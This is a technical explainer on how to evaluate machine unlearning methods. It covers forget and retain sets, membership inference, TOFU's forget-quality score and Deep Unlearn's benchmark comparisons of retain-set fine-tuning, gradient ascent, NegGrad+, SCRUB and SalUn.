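# Baselines for evaluating machine unlearning: retain-set fine-tuning, gradient ascent and language-model methods

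## What an unlearning result has to show

Machine unlearning is a set of techniques for removing the influence of chosen training data, or a chosen piece of knowledge, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015. Much of the early research responded to European data-protection law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Researchers often interpret that right as covering trained models as well as databases, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that the legal question is still open. Later work extended the term to removing copyrighted novels, artistic styles, planted backdoors and knowledge that could help somebody make a weapon.

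Suppose a company has trained a classifier to name the object in a photograph, using pictures that many people uploaded, and one user asks the company to delete hers. Her pictures are the forget set, and everybody else's are the retain set. The classifier trained on both is the original model. The company could fully meet the request by discarding this classifier and training a new one, the retrained model, on the retain set alone. Retraining a large model after every request costs far too much, so an unlearning method adjusts the original model's weights to try to bring it close to the retrained model at a small fraction of the cost.

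A neural network uses the same weights for many things at once, so training it on new data can overwrite what it learned before. This is called catastrophic forgetting. It can ruin a model's performance on the retain set. It can also erode what the model learned from the forget set, even without an unlearning method, which makes it an alternative explanation for a good unlearning result.

### Removing data and removing knowledge

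Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that the literature conflates two problems. The first, which they call untraining, is to undo the effect of training on particular examples, as a user's deletion request requires. The second, for which they would reserve the term unlearning, is to remove a whole behaviour or body of knowledge when the forget set contains only some examples of it. Since most authors use "unlearning" for both, "data removal" and "knowledge removal" are clearer labels.

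Data removal has a reference that mathematics can state. Let D be all the training data, S the forget set and A the training procedure, so that A(D) is the original model and A(D∖S) the retrained model. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), so A(D∖S) is really a distribution over models. An unlearning method U satisfies the usual definition, with tolerances ε and δ, if for every set R of possible models

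Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ,

and if the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. With both tolerances at zero the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. Checking the condition directly takes many trained models. The guidelines of a 2023 unlearning competition at the NeurIPS conference involved more than 500 copies, which is out of the question for large language models. Researchers therefore usually train one retrained model, or a few, and compare behaviour.

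For knowledge removal, the matching reference would be a model trained without S_full, the complete set of training examples that carry the behaviour. The two goals coincide if the forget set already contains all of these examples, but usually nobody can list them. Bogen and colleagues give the example of removing "Spiderman" from an image generator. If the developer deletes every copyrighted picture it can identify, photographs of people in Spiderman costumes remain. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form would remove far more than requested. Even perfect deletion would not guarantee removal, because a model can generalise from the remaining data and may, for example, produce a telephone number it never trained on.

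Language models add a practical obstacle, because outside researchers seldom know what text went into pretraining (the long first phase of training on general text). The forget set they use for a hazardous subject may never have been part of it. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) observe in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that some requests specify a fact or a capability rather than a training subset, and such requests need an explicit target and reference. Studies of hazardous knowledge mostly compare the model before and after unlearning instead, commonly using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber-security risks.

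Mixing up the two goals has led to bad predictions. Goel and co-authors (2024), whom Triantafillou and colleagues cite, tried to clean models of corrupted training data. Methods that worked when the forget set held every corrupted example failed badly when it held only some, because they removed the examples in the forget set but left the corruption in place.

### The measurements

Image-classification studies most often measure accuracy, and they measure it on the forget set, the retain set, and test data that no model trained on. *Deep Unlearn* (2024), a benchmark of image-classification methods, treats the retrained model's accuracy on each set as the optimum, so what matters is how far the unlearned model's accuracy is from it, in either direction.

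Membership inference is a test that guesses from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. Models tend to have a lower loss (a smaller prediction error) on examples they trained on, so a low loss suggests a member. The usual score is the area under the curve, or AUC, which equals the chance that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, a benchmark built on news articles and the Harry Potter books, use a variant called Min-K% Prob, which looks only at the least probable words of a passage, on the premise that unfamiliar text contains more surprising words. They then subtract the retrained model's AUC from the unlearned model's and divide the difference by the retrained model's AUC. A result far from zero means that unlearning failed. Either the loss on the forget set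 is still too low, which they call under-unlearning, or the method has pushed it abnormally high, which is over-unlearning and reveals the examples just as surely. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that Min-K% Prob can vary a good deal with the random sample of texts. Membership inference is also suited only to testing data removal, because a model may give no sign of having trained on the forget set and still hold all the knowledge the set was meant to represent.

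Evaluations of language models usually measure text overlap instead of accuracy. The usual score, ROUGE-L, measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. *MUSE* uses it to test both verbatim memory and knowledge. To test verbatim memory, Lee and colleagues give the model the opening of a passage and compare its continuation with the true one. This is a simple form of extraction, which means prompting a model to reproduce memorised text. To test knowledge, they ask questions about the passage and compare the answers. Low overlap alone is weak evidence of unlearning, because a model that refuses to answer scores low even if it keeps its knowledge. Overlap scores can also miss paraphrases. Li and co-authors (2025), in work that Triantafillou and colleagues discuss, found that models treated with gradient ascent (training that raises the loss on the forget set)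 stopped producing the target sentences but still produced the same content in other words.

Utility is the model's performance on everything it should still be able to do. It covers the retain set, subjects close to the forgotten material, and general benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. A forgetting score means little without a measure of utility, because a method can always score well on forgetting by destroying the model.

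### Why forget-set accuracy should not fall to zero

For data removal, a successful method should usually give the model the same accuracy on the forget set as a model retrained without that data, rather than make it fail there, as newcomers often assume. If the user in the example had uploaded 100 photographs of cats and mistakenly labelled ten of them "chair", the original model would reproduce all 100 labels. A retrained model would have learned about cats from other people's pictures, so it might name the cat in 86 of the 90 correctly labelled photographs, but it would have no reason to call any cat a chair. Its accuracy on the forget set would then be 86%, which is the target for the unlearned model.

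Feldman (2020) defined the memorisation score of an example as the probability that a model classifies it correctly when it is in the training data, minus the probability when it is not. A mislabelled picture of a cat scores near one, while an ordinary one scores near zero. If every example in a forget set scores near zero, the correct response to the deletion request is to leave the model almost unchanged. A method that sharply reduces accuracy on them is wrong, because it must have either damaged the model's recognition of cats in general or taught it to treat this user's pictures differently, which leaves a trace that a membership test can detect.

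For knowledge removal, the score should be lower, because the model should perform as if it had never learned the subject. The target is seldom zero, though, because a model that doesn't know the subject would still get about 25% of four-option questions right by guessing. A score well below that suggests the model can still identify the right answers and is avoiding them.

### TOFU and its retrained reference

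Retraining a commercial language model to check an unlearning method is too expensive. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, avoided this expense by testing unlearning on facts a model learns in fine-tuning, the short phase of further training that follows pretraining. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. Because the authors do not exist, the fine-tuning data are the only source of the facts. An early version reflected GPT-4's habits (many authors were born in 1975, and book titles were full of "echoes" and "whispers"), so they specified each author's birthplace, genre, parents' occupations and other attributes in advance.

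They then fine-tuned two public models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 200 authors. This raised Llama-2-7B's ROUGE score on questions from the dataset from 0.36 to 0.98. The fine-tuned models serve as the original models. The forget set is 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10% of the data). The retrained model, which they call the retain model, is a fresh copy of the same public model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. Training it takes five passes over a few thousand short texts.

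*TOFU* has two main scores. One of them, model utility, draws on three datasets: the retained fictitious authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. On each, Maini and colleagues measure the probability of the right answer, the ROUGE overlap of the generated answer, and a quantity based on the truth ratio, explained below. Utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so one very low value pulls it down sharply. For example, eight values of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an arithmetic mean of about 0.81 but a harmonic mean of about 0.31.

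The other score, forget quality, is based on the truth ratio. For each question, GPT-4 supplied a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers in the same form, such as "Romance" for a fictitious novelist who writes historical fiction. The truth ratio is the model's average probability for the wrong answers divided by its probability for the paraphrase, with every probability adjusted for length. A low ratio means that the model favours the correct answer. Computing the ratio for every question in the forget set gives one distribution for the unlearned model and another for the retain model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then converts the largest gap between the two cumulative curves into a p-value, which is the forget quality. A high value means that the test found no clear difference between the models, while a value below 0.05 is conventionally taken as evidence that they differ.

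In the published sanity checks, two retain models compared on the same forget questions gave forget-quality p-values between 0.77 and 0.99, as they should. The original model, before any unlearning, scored about 10⁻¹⁹ against the retain model on the 10% split but only 5 × 10⁻⁴ on the 1% split. The 1% split has 40 questions and the 10% split has 400, so the test has much less power on the smaller split, and forget quality is not comparable between them. The untouched public model scored 0.003 on the 10% split even though it never trained on any of the authors, so a model can score low without knowing the forget set. It also lacks what the retain model learned from the other 180 authors, probably including the style of the answers.

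Maini and colleagues caution that a model reduced to gibberish may give equally tiny probabilities to right and wrong answers. Its truth ratio could then be close to the retain model's, which would give it a high forget quality. Because damage might have this effect, forget quality should be read only alongside utility, though a model with random weights had a forget quality of only about 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% split.

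### References for pretrained models

*TOFU* covers only facts that a model learned in fine-tuning. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) still use its design to build their reference in *FIT to Forget*, because they do not have the pretraining corpus and so cannot retrain on it. For text learned in pretraining, Yao and co-authors (2024) proposed a substitute called approximate retraining in *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models*. They measure the original model on unseen text from the same domain as the forget set, and use that score to estimate how a retrained model would score on the forget set. They reason that the forget set is a tiny part of the pretraining data, so a retrained model would be nearly the same as the original, and the forget set would be unseen text to it. They applied this method to Yi-6B, an open language model, with three forget sets.

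| Forget set | Accuracy of the original model (%) | Estimated accuracy after retraining (%) | Membership-inference AUC of the original model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 arXiv papers | 69.02 | 68.98 | 50.77 |
| 2,000 GitHub files | 80.65 | 72.91 | 81.93 |
| 100 books | 55.26 | 50.65 | 74.03 |

The target values lie a few points below the starting values, far from zero. In the arXiv row, the original model does no better on the papers to be unlearned than on unseen ones, and the membership test cannot tell the two apart even before unlearning, so an AUC near 50% afterwards is no evidence of success. According to Xu and co-authors' survey, the original model's role in an evaluation is to establish that the material to be unlearned was present in the first place.

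The estimate depends on how closely the two collections of text match. If the unseen books are harder than the forgotten ones, the target comes out too low. Text that is certainly unseen is also hard to find, as *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) notes, because developers do not disclose how they filtered their data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided the guesswork by pretraining pairs of models at 1 and 8 billion parameters. In each pair, one model trained on an ordinary corpus and the other on the same corpus with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted. The ordinary model is a real counterpart that never trained on the insertions. But it lacks all of them, so it is not quite the retrained model for a forget set that contains only some.

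### What a drop leaves open

A reference of any of these sorts shows how far a model has moved towards the target, but not what moved it. Wei and colleagues also trained six models with the sensitive text inserted at different stages of pretraining, and found that ordinary training on other material can make a model forget the text if it does not appear again. *Second-Order Information Matters* (2024) includes one pass of plain fine-tuning on the kept data among its baselines, because this alone is expected to weaken the model's memory of the data to be forgotten.

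General damage to the model can produce the same drop. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) reports results for gradient ascent on Zephyr-7B-beta, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with the original model as the benchmark because retraining was impractical. Accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.27 on the WMDP biology questions, close to guessing, and from 0.58 to 0.41 on MMLU. The drop in biology accuracy may come partly from removed biology knowledge and partly from a weaker general ability to answer exam questions, and these scores don't separate the two effects. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Llama-3-8B for one deletion request after another. Within 25 requests, accuracy had dropped steeply on both the forget and retain data.

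A new unlearning method nearly always trains the model further and disturbs its weights. If the model's score on the forget set falls, the part of the method that targets the forget set may be responsible, but continued training on the retain set or a few crude steps of gradient ascent might have produced the same fall. Distinguishing these explanations requires running the simpler procedures on the same original model.

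## The minimum set of controls, with a worked comparison

These simpler procedures act as controls. A researcher runs them on the same forget and retain sets as the new method and scores them with the same measurements. If a control matches the new method's result, the method's extra parts have no demonstrated effect. Four controls cover the main alternative explanations for a drop in performance on the forget set.

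### Rival explanations and their controls

Retain-set fine-tuning, which continues training on the retain set with no forgetting term, tests whether further training alone caused a drop in forget-set accuracy. Suppose a new method lowers accuracy on the forget set from 98% to 56%, and equally long fine-tuning on the retain set alone lowers it to 55%. The forgetting term then has no visible effect on this measure. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, raises the same concern about benchmarks that first teach a model the target facts by fine-tuning. A later loss of those facts may be partly due to catastrophic forgetting, which makes the effect of the unlearning method hard to isolate.

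Gradient ascent tests whether raising the loss on the forget set is enough to produce the drop in forget score. If a few steps of it reach the same forget score with the same utility, a more elaborate way of raising the loss has no advantage. However, ascent often damages the rest of the model, so it is easy to beat.

A method that beats gradient ascent may do so only because it also trains on the retain set. Combined ascent and descent, called NegGrad+ in image work and GradDiff in language-model work, controls for this by adding the two losses with fixed weights. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) does not include this control. It compares five ways to remove the influence of wrongly labelled training examples from a classifier: gradient ascent, retain-set fine-tuning, training on random labels, and two more elaborate methods called SalUn and MUNBa. At each step, MUNBa computes gradients on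 the forget and retain sets and uses a bargaining rule to choose an update based on both. If MUNBa did better than gradient ascent, the cause might be the bargaining rule or simply the use of a retain gradient. Comparing MUNBa with NegGrad+ would help separate these explanations.

A method can pass all three of these tests and still be no better than published methods, so the fourth control is an established method for the same type of model. For image classifiers, this might be SCRUB, which trains a copy of the original model to match the original's outputs on the retain set and diverge from them on the forget set, or SalUn, which finds the weights that most affect the loss on the forget set and concentrates the forgetting on them. A language model needs a method designed for text, such as LLMU.

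| Rival explanation of the drop | Control | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Further training alone made the model forget | Retain-set fine-tuning | A similar forget score with no forgetting term |
| Any increase in the forget-set loss would do | Gradient ascent | A similar forget score at similar utility |
| A plain mixture of the two losses would do | Combined ascent and descent | A similar forget score at similar utility |
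| Existing methods already achieve as much | A published method made for that type of model | An equal or better forget score at equal or better utility |

For data removal, a "better" forget score is one closer to the retrained model's.

### The two-by-two design

The first three controls are versions of a single procedure. Let w be the model's weights, L_R(w) its average loss on the retain set and L_F(w) its average loss on the forget set. Starting from the original model, the researcher trains to minimise

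r · L_R(w) − f · L_F(w),

where r and f are zero or positive numbers that set the strength of each term. The minus sign means that minimising the whole expression raises the loss on the forget set. Switching each term on or off gives four conditions.

| | Retain term off (r = 0) | Retain term on (r > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Forget term off (f = 0)** | Original model, unchanged | Retain-set fine-tuning |
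| **Forget term on (f > 0)** | Gradient ascent | Combined ascent and descent |

The right-hand column isolates the effect of the forget term when the model also trains on the retain set, as in most proposed methods. The bottom row shows the effect of adding retain-set training to gradient ascent. The original model is needed to tell whether fine-tuning changed the forget score. The retrained model is not in the grid because it is the target and does not start from the original model's weights.

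The effects of retain-set fine-tuning and gradient ascent need not be additive. Retain-set training may repair much of the damage that ascent causes, but it may also undo some of the forgetting. A study therefore has to run the mixture as well, because separate results for fine-tuning and ascent don't show how the mixture will perform.

A new method usually replaces one of the terms with something more complicated, such as random labels instead of gradient ascent, or restricts which weights may change. Its closest control is the one that uses the same data. A method with access to both sets needs to outperform the mixture, while one designed for when the retain set is no longer available can fairly be compared mainly with gradient ascent.

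### The set-up of Deep Unlearn

The image-classification benchmark *Deep Unlearn*, by Cadet and colleagues, includes all four conditions along with many published methods. It reports that most new methods had until then been compared with only three baselines: fine-tuning, gradient ascent and successive random labels (training on the forget set with randomly assigned labels). Those three baselines do not include the mixture.

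Cadet and colleagues tested 18 methods: the three usual baselines, seven from high-ranking entries in the 2023 NeurIPS competition, and eight from recent papers, including NegGrad+, SCRUB and SalUn. They used five datasets, which were MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (items of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes), and UTKFace (faces). They ran the methods on ResNet18, a convolutional network, and TinyViT, a small vision transformer, each with about 11 million weights. They tested UTKFace only on ResNet18, so there are nine combinations of dataset and network.

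For each combination they trained ten original models from different random starting weights, and ten retrained models from the same starting weights. The forget set was a random 10% of the training data. Every method then went through three searches of 100 trials each to find its best hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data). The searches minimised the sum of four quantities:

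⅓ |RA(U) − RA(R)| + ⅓ |FA(U) − FA(R)| + ⅓ |VA(U) − VA(R)| + Disc(U).

RA, FA and VA are accuracies on the retain set, the forget set and a separate validation set. U is the unlearned model and R is the retrained one. Disc is a membership-inference score that equals zero when an attacker cannot tell forget-set examples from validation examples. The researchers then ran each method with the chosen settings on all ten original models, producing 310 unlearned models per method and combination, or 50,220 in total.

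### Results on CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 shows the differences most clearly. It has only 500 training images per class, and a network memorises many of them. The accuracies below are for ResNet18.

| Model | Retain-set accuracy | Forget-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Retain-set fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.89 | 0.59 |
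| SCRUB | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| SalUn | 0.98 | 0.49 |

The original model classifies 98% of the forget set correctly and the retrained model only 55%, so unlearning should lower forget-set accuracy by 43 percentage points. Fine-tuning alone produced all of that drop, though its retain-set accuracy was two points below the retrained model's. A researcher who had compared only SalUn with the original model would have seen a 49-point drop with no loss of retain-set accuracy, and might have credited the whole drop to SalUn's selection of weights.

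SCRUB and SalUn lowered forget-set accuracy five or six points past the target. A table that ranked the lowest forget-set accuracy as best would place both above fine-tuning, with gradient ascent first at 0.33. But gradient ascent also lowered retain-set accuracy to 0.34, so it damaged the model's ability to classify the two sets about equally.

The effects of the two terms are not additive across the four conditions of the grid. Retain-set training alone lowered forget-set accuracy by 43 points and ascent alone lowered it by 65, but the two together lowered it by only 39. The retain term also prevented most of the damage to retain-set accuracy, which was 0.89 with the mixture and 0.34 with ascent alone. The grid compares the best version of each procedure that the searches found. Each condition therefore had its own learning rate and length of training, so the differences between conditions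 are not due only to the terms.

Fine-tuning is NegGrad+ with f set to zero, so a thorough search over NegGrad+'s settings should find something about as good as fine-tuning. NegGrad+ probably did worse because of the range of settings searched or the difficulty of searching it, as well as any harm the ascent term does.

### The retention-deviation score

To rank the methods, Cadet and colleagues combine three accuracies into one number. They divide the unlearned model's accuracy on the retain set by the retrained model's accuracy on it, and do the same for the forget set and the test set. A ratio of one is a perfect match. The retention deviation is the sum of the three distances from one:

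RetDev = |1 − RA(U)/RA(R)| + |1 − FA(U)/FA(R)| + |1 − TA(U)/TA(R)|,

where TA is accuracy on the test set. For example, the original ResNet18 model on CIFAR-10 has ratios of 0.96, 1.10 and 0.98, so its deviation is 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.16.

On CIFAR-100 with ResNet18, the deviation was 0.05 for fine-tuning, 0.29 for NegGrad+ and 1.61 for gradient ascent. The original model's retain-set and forget-set accuracies alone give it a deviation of about 0.80. Gradient ascent therefore left the model roughly twice as far from the target as it had been before any unlearning. The other eight combinations gave these deviations:

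| Dataset and network | Original | Fine-tuning | Gradient ascent | NegGrad+ | SCRUB | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet18 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 | failed | 0.01 |
| FashionMNIST, ResNet18 | 0.08 | 0.02 | failed | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| UTKFace, ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.34 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| MNIST, TinyViT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
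| FashionMNIST, TinyViT | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, TinyViT | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-100, TinyViT | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

"Failed" means that the method did not yield ten usable models. Where gradient ascent did yield ten, they were further from the retrained model than the original model was with no unlearning, even after 300 trials to find good settings. Fine-tuning came closer to the retrained model than NegGrad+ did in seven of the nine combinations. However, NegGrad+, SCRUB and SalUn were all slightly closer than fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, and SalUn was clearly closer on CIFAR-100 with TinyViT.

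The MNIST rows carry almost no information. The retrained model classifies about 99% of the forgotten digits correctly, so the original model is already within 0.01 of the target. A new method could achieve an excellent deviation on MNIST without changing the model.

### Overall ranks

To avoid ranking methods on tiny differences, Cadet and colleagues use a clustering procedure to sort them into best, average and worst groups within each combination. They then rank the methods overall, first by how often each falls in the best group. By retention deviation, fine-tuning and Masked Small Gradients tie for first place, each reaching the best group eight times out of nine. NegGrad+ reached it five times and ties for fifth. Gradient ascent never reached the best group, and only Fisher Forgetting, which failed in every combination, ranks below it.

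Masked Small Gradients decides which weights to update by accumulating gradients from descent on the retain set and ascent on the forget set. The second-place method, a competition entry that prunes and partly resets the network, ignores the forget set and trains the model to reproduce the original's outputs on the retain set. Two of the three leading methods by this measure therefore never use the data they are supposed to remove. According to the benchmark paper, many of the other methods also include a stage of retain-set training, so part of their success may come from the same source as fine-tuning's.

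The paper concludes that fine-tuning is a reasonable baseline, and that NegGrad+ should replace gradient ascent as the standard baseline that uses the forget set. The figures support the second recommendation for ranking image classifiers. Gradient ascent is still useful as a control because it shows how much the forget score can drop from damage alone. However, beating it in this setting is only weak evidence for a new method.

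On CIFAR-100 with ResNet18, fine-tuning ran only about five times faster than retraining, so the model received a substantial amount of further training. These results therefore provide little evidence about the effect of a single short pass over the retain set.

### Membership inference

Fine-tuning does less well on the benchmark's other main measure, indiscernibility. For each unlearned model, Cadet and colleagues train a simple classifier to tell forget-set examples from unseen ones by their losses. They convert its accuracy a into a score, 1 − |2a − 1|, which is one when the classifier can only guess and zero when it is always right. Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose, which transposes the weights of the convolutional layers, were in the best group in all nine combinations. Fine-tuning was in the best group in six and shares third place, behind five methods. The researchers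 suggest this may be because fine-tuning neither targets the forget set nor deliberately disturbs the weights.

The gaps are small. Fine-tuning scored between 0.98 and 1.00 in every setting except CIFAR-100 with ResNet18. On UTKFace, it raised the score from the original model's 0.61 to 1.00. The results of this attack give little reason to think that a fine-tuned model reveals much more than one treated with a leading method.

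A model can also score high on membership inference when it no longer works. On CIFAR-100 with TinyViT, a method that retrains only the last layers of the network scored 0.98 while its accuracy on the retain set fell to 0.24. A model that performs badly on everything has similar losses on forgotten and unseen examples, so membership inference scores need to be reported with accuracy.

The researchers also tested the leading methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 using a stronger attack, U-LiRA. The simple attack applies one rule to all examples, whereas U-LiRA examines each example separately, comparing the outputs of models that unlearned it with those of models that never trained on it. This required 64 trained models, each with ten different splits into forget and retain sets, for a total of 640 unlearned models per method. The researchers found that Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose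 resisted the attack. They did not claim this for fine-tuning, and they warned that methods that rely on retain-set training may inherit its weakness to membership inference. The case for fine-tuning is therefore much stronger on accuracy than on privacy.

### Limits of the comparison

The most important limit is the search for each method's settings. Three of the search's four terms measure the distance to the retrained model, which a company with a real deletion request would not have. Fine-tuning exactly matches the retrained model's forget-set accuracy of 0.55 partly because the researchers chose its settings to do so. All the methods had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but the scores show what each method can do at its best, not how close a user could get without knowing the target.

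The original models are a second reason for caution. On CIFAR-100 with TinyViT, the original model reached only 0.87 accuracy on the retain set, while the retrained model reached 1.00 under the same training settings. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy to 1.00, so about 0.13 of its 0.46 reduction in retention deviation came from fitting the retain set better. On CIFAR-10 with TinyViT, fine-tuning similarly raised retain-set accuracy from 0.92 to 1.00, which accounted for all of the net improvement. Forgetting still explains most of the gain on CIFAR-100, because forget-set accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.56 against a target of 0.60. But a method with no retain-set training could not have corrected the shortfall in retain-set accuracy, which worsens its score.

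The forget set was also a random sample, which mixes ordinary examples with ones that the original model had to memorise. Cadet and colleagues did not test removing an entire class or especially difficult examples, and they kept the forget set at 10% with only one deletion request. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes fine-tuning methods as often effective for examples with low memorisation. The good average results on random samples may therefore not hold for a forget set of mislabelled or rare pictures.

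### Later benchmarks

*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* covers the full grid with five methods: fine-tuning, gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SalUn and L1-Sparse. L1-Sparse is fine-tuning with an added penalty that favours sparse weights, so comparing it with plain fine-tuning can separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of retain-set training.

*RULER* (2026), which tests unlearning on a model's internal representations, also runs the three simple controls and SCRUB from the same original model. It uses a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ for all four methods, whatever the dataset or forget-set size. Fine-tuning, NegGrad+ and SCRUB each run for ten passes, and gradient ascent runs for five. Because the rate is the same, a difference between fine-tuning and NegGrad+ is easier to attribute to the forget term than in *Deep Unlearn*, where the settings also differ. But a rate that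 suits one method may be far too high or too low for another.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) shows how serious this drawback can be. It compares two methods under identical settings on models that process both images and text. KL Min combines gradient ascent with a KL term, a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities, while RMU alters the model's internal activations on the forget set. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, RMU performed clearly better and KL Min seemed to have no effect. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, KL Min was better by a wide margin. After a separate search for each method, combined gradient ascent and descent, which the paper calls GADiff, gave the best overall balance on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct.

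This looks like a better result for the mixture than the one in *Deep Unlearn*, but the two benchmarks score methods differently. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* ranks methods by average performance on held-out retain examples minus average performance on held-out forget examples, so more forgetting always raises the score. A similar subtraction on the CIFAR-100 accuracies above gives 0.49 for SalUn, 0.47 for SCRUB, 0.45 for the retrained model, 0.43 for fine-tuning and 0.30 for NegGrad+. SalUn and SCRUB would then beat the retrained model, which never trained on the forget set. This makes sense if the aim is to remove knowledge, but not if the aim is to match retraining. In both benchmarks, the mixture is a much stronger baseline than gradient ascent alone, and a study that omits it leaves out a simple method that may beat its own.

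Fine-tuning on retain data alone can raise a forget score as well as lower it. In the image example, training on other people's photographs mostly weakened the memory of the deleted ones. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports the opposite effect for language models on *TOFU*, the benchmark of fictitious authors. A model that had never seen the held-out questions became significantly more accurate on them after fine-tuning only on retain data, which the paper attributes to spurious correlations between the two sets. So if a method with a retain term leaves the score unchanged, its forget term may have had no effect, or it may have cancelled a rise caused by the retain data. Comparing the method only with the original model cannot distinguish these cases, but a control fine-tuned only on retain data shows any such rise directly.

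## Running the retain-set fine-tuning control

Retain-set fine-tuning is the easiest control to run because it needs no unlearning code. Papers list it as "fine-tune", "FT" or, in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024), "GradDesc". But it is easy to train too briefly or with too low a learning rate, which leaves the model almost unchanged. Beating such a control is not good evidence that an unlearning method works.

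### Procedure

The control starts from the original model's weights and minimises the retain loss L_R(w). It uses the same loss function as the original training, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label or next word. At each update, the researcher draws a batch of retain examples, computes the gradient of their loss and moves the weights a small step against the gradient.

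The two runs should differ only in the method's forget term, so that the comparison isolates its effect. Both should start from the same original model, because some models are easier to unlearn from than others. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, found that the same procedure removed more from models whose original training included early stopping and CutMix, which trains on images patched together from two photographs.

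The control must also use the same retain examples as the method, because those examples can directly affect the forget score. Correctly labelled pictures of cats can correct what a model learned from mislabelled ones, and paraphrases of a text in the forget set can keep its content in the model. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned their control on all 3,600 retained question-and-answer pairs from *TOFU*, but used a sample of only 400 for combined gradient ascent and descent. A difference between these two baselines could come from the forget term or from the other 3,200 pairs.

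Training duration is best counted in updates, because a pass through the data can mean very different amounts of training. Suppose a method makes five passes through a forget set of 400 examples in batches of 16, pairing each batch with one of retain data. It makes 125 updates, while a single pass through 3,600 retain examples at the same batch size makes 225. *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (2025) fixes the total number of passes for every method. One of its methods spends half its passes on gradient ascent and half on fine-tuning, so a control that only fine-tunes makes twice as many passes through the retain set. Running only the fine-tuning stage on the original model gives a control that isolates the effect of the ascent stage.

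The optimiser matters because the retain loss is usually close to zero when fine-tuning starts. Plain gradient descent takes tiny steps when the gradient is tiny, while Adam rescales the gradient and can still move the weights a long way. Weight decay shrinks all the weights at every step, so it can weaken the forget set's influence on the model even when the gradient of the retain loss is zero.

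The two runs should also update the same weights. Many language-model methods train only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the rest of the model fixed. For these methods, a control that fine-tunes the whole model would be a different intervention from the one under test.

### Learning rate and duration

The learning rate and the number of passes largely determine how far the model moves from its starting point. Training usually ends at a very low learning rate, and a control that continues at that rate will barely change the model. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, trained their original image classifiers for 182 passes at a rate that started at 0.1 and decayed. For the fine-tuning control, they raised the rate to 0.01 and ran 10 passes. Too high a rate damages the model and lowers the retain score along with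 the forget score.

Retain-set fine-tuning should be run as two controls. The first uses the tested method's learning rate and number of updates, to show what the forget term adds under those conditions. The second has its own search over learning rates and durations, since the best rate differs between methods, to show how well fine-tuning can do. Lu and colleagues searched four learning rates for their baselines, from 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, but limited fine-tuning to one pass. Recording the forget and retain scores at intervals helps because, if the forget score is still falling at the end, a longer run might have matched the new method.

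### Why fine-tuning may forget nothing

Ding and colleagues give a mathematical explanation of why fine-tuning can leave the forget set untouched. They study linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of an example's features. Their model is overparameterised, meaning that it has more weights than training examples, so many different sets of weights fit the data exactly. They define three models:

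- The original model has the smallest weights (the shortest vector w) that fit all the training data exactly.
- The fine-tuned model has the weights closest to the original model's that fit the retain data exactly.
- The retrained model has the smallest weights that fit the retain data exactly.

Gradient descent reaches these solutions because it changes the weights only in directions that affect the model's predictions on the training data. The original model already fits the retain set, which was part of its training data, so the closest solution is the original model itself and fine-tuning changes nothing.

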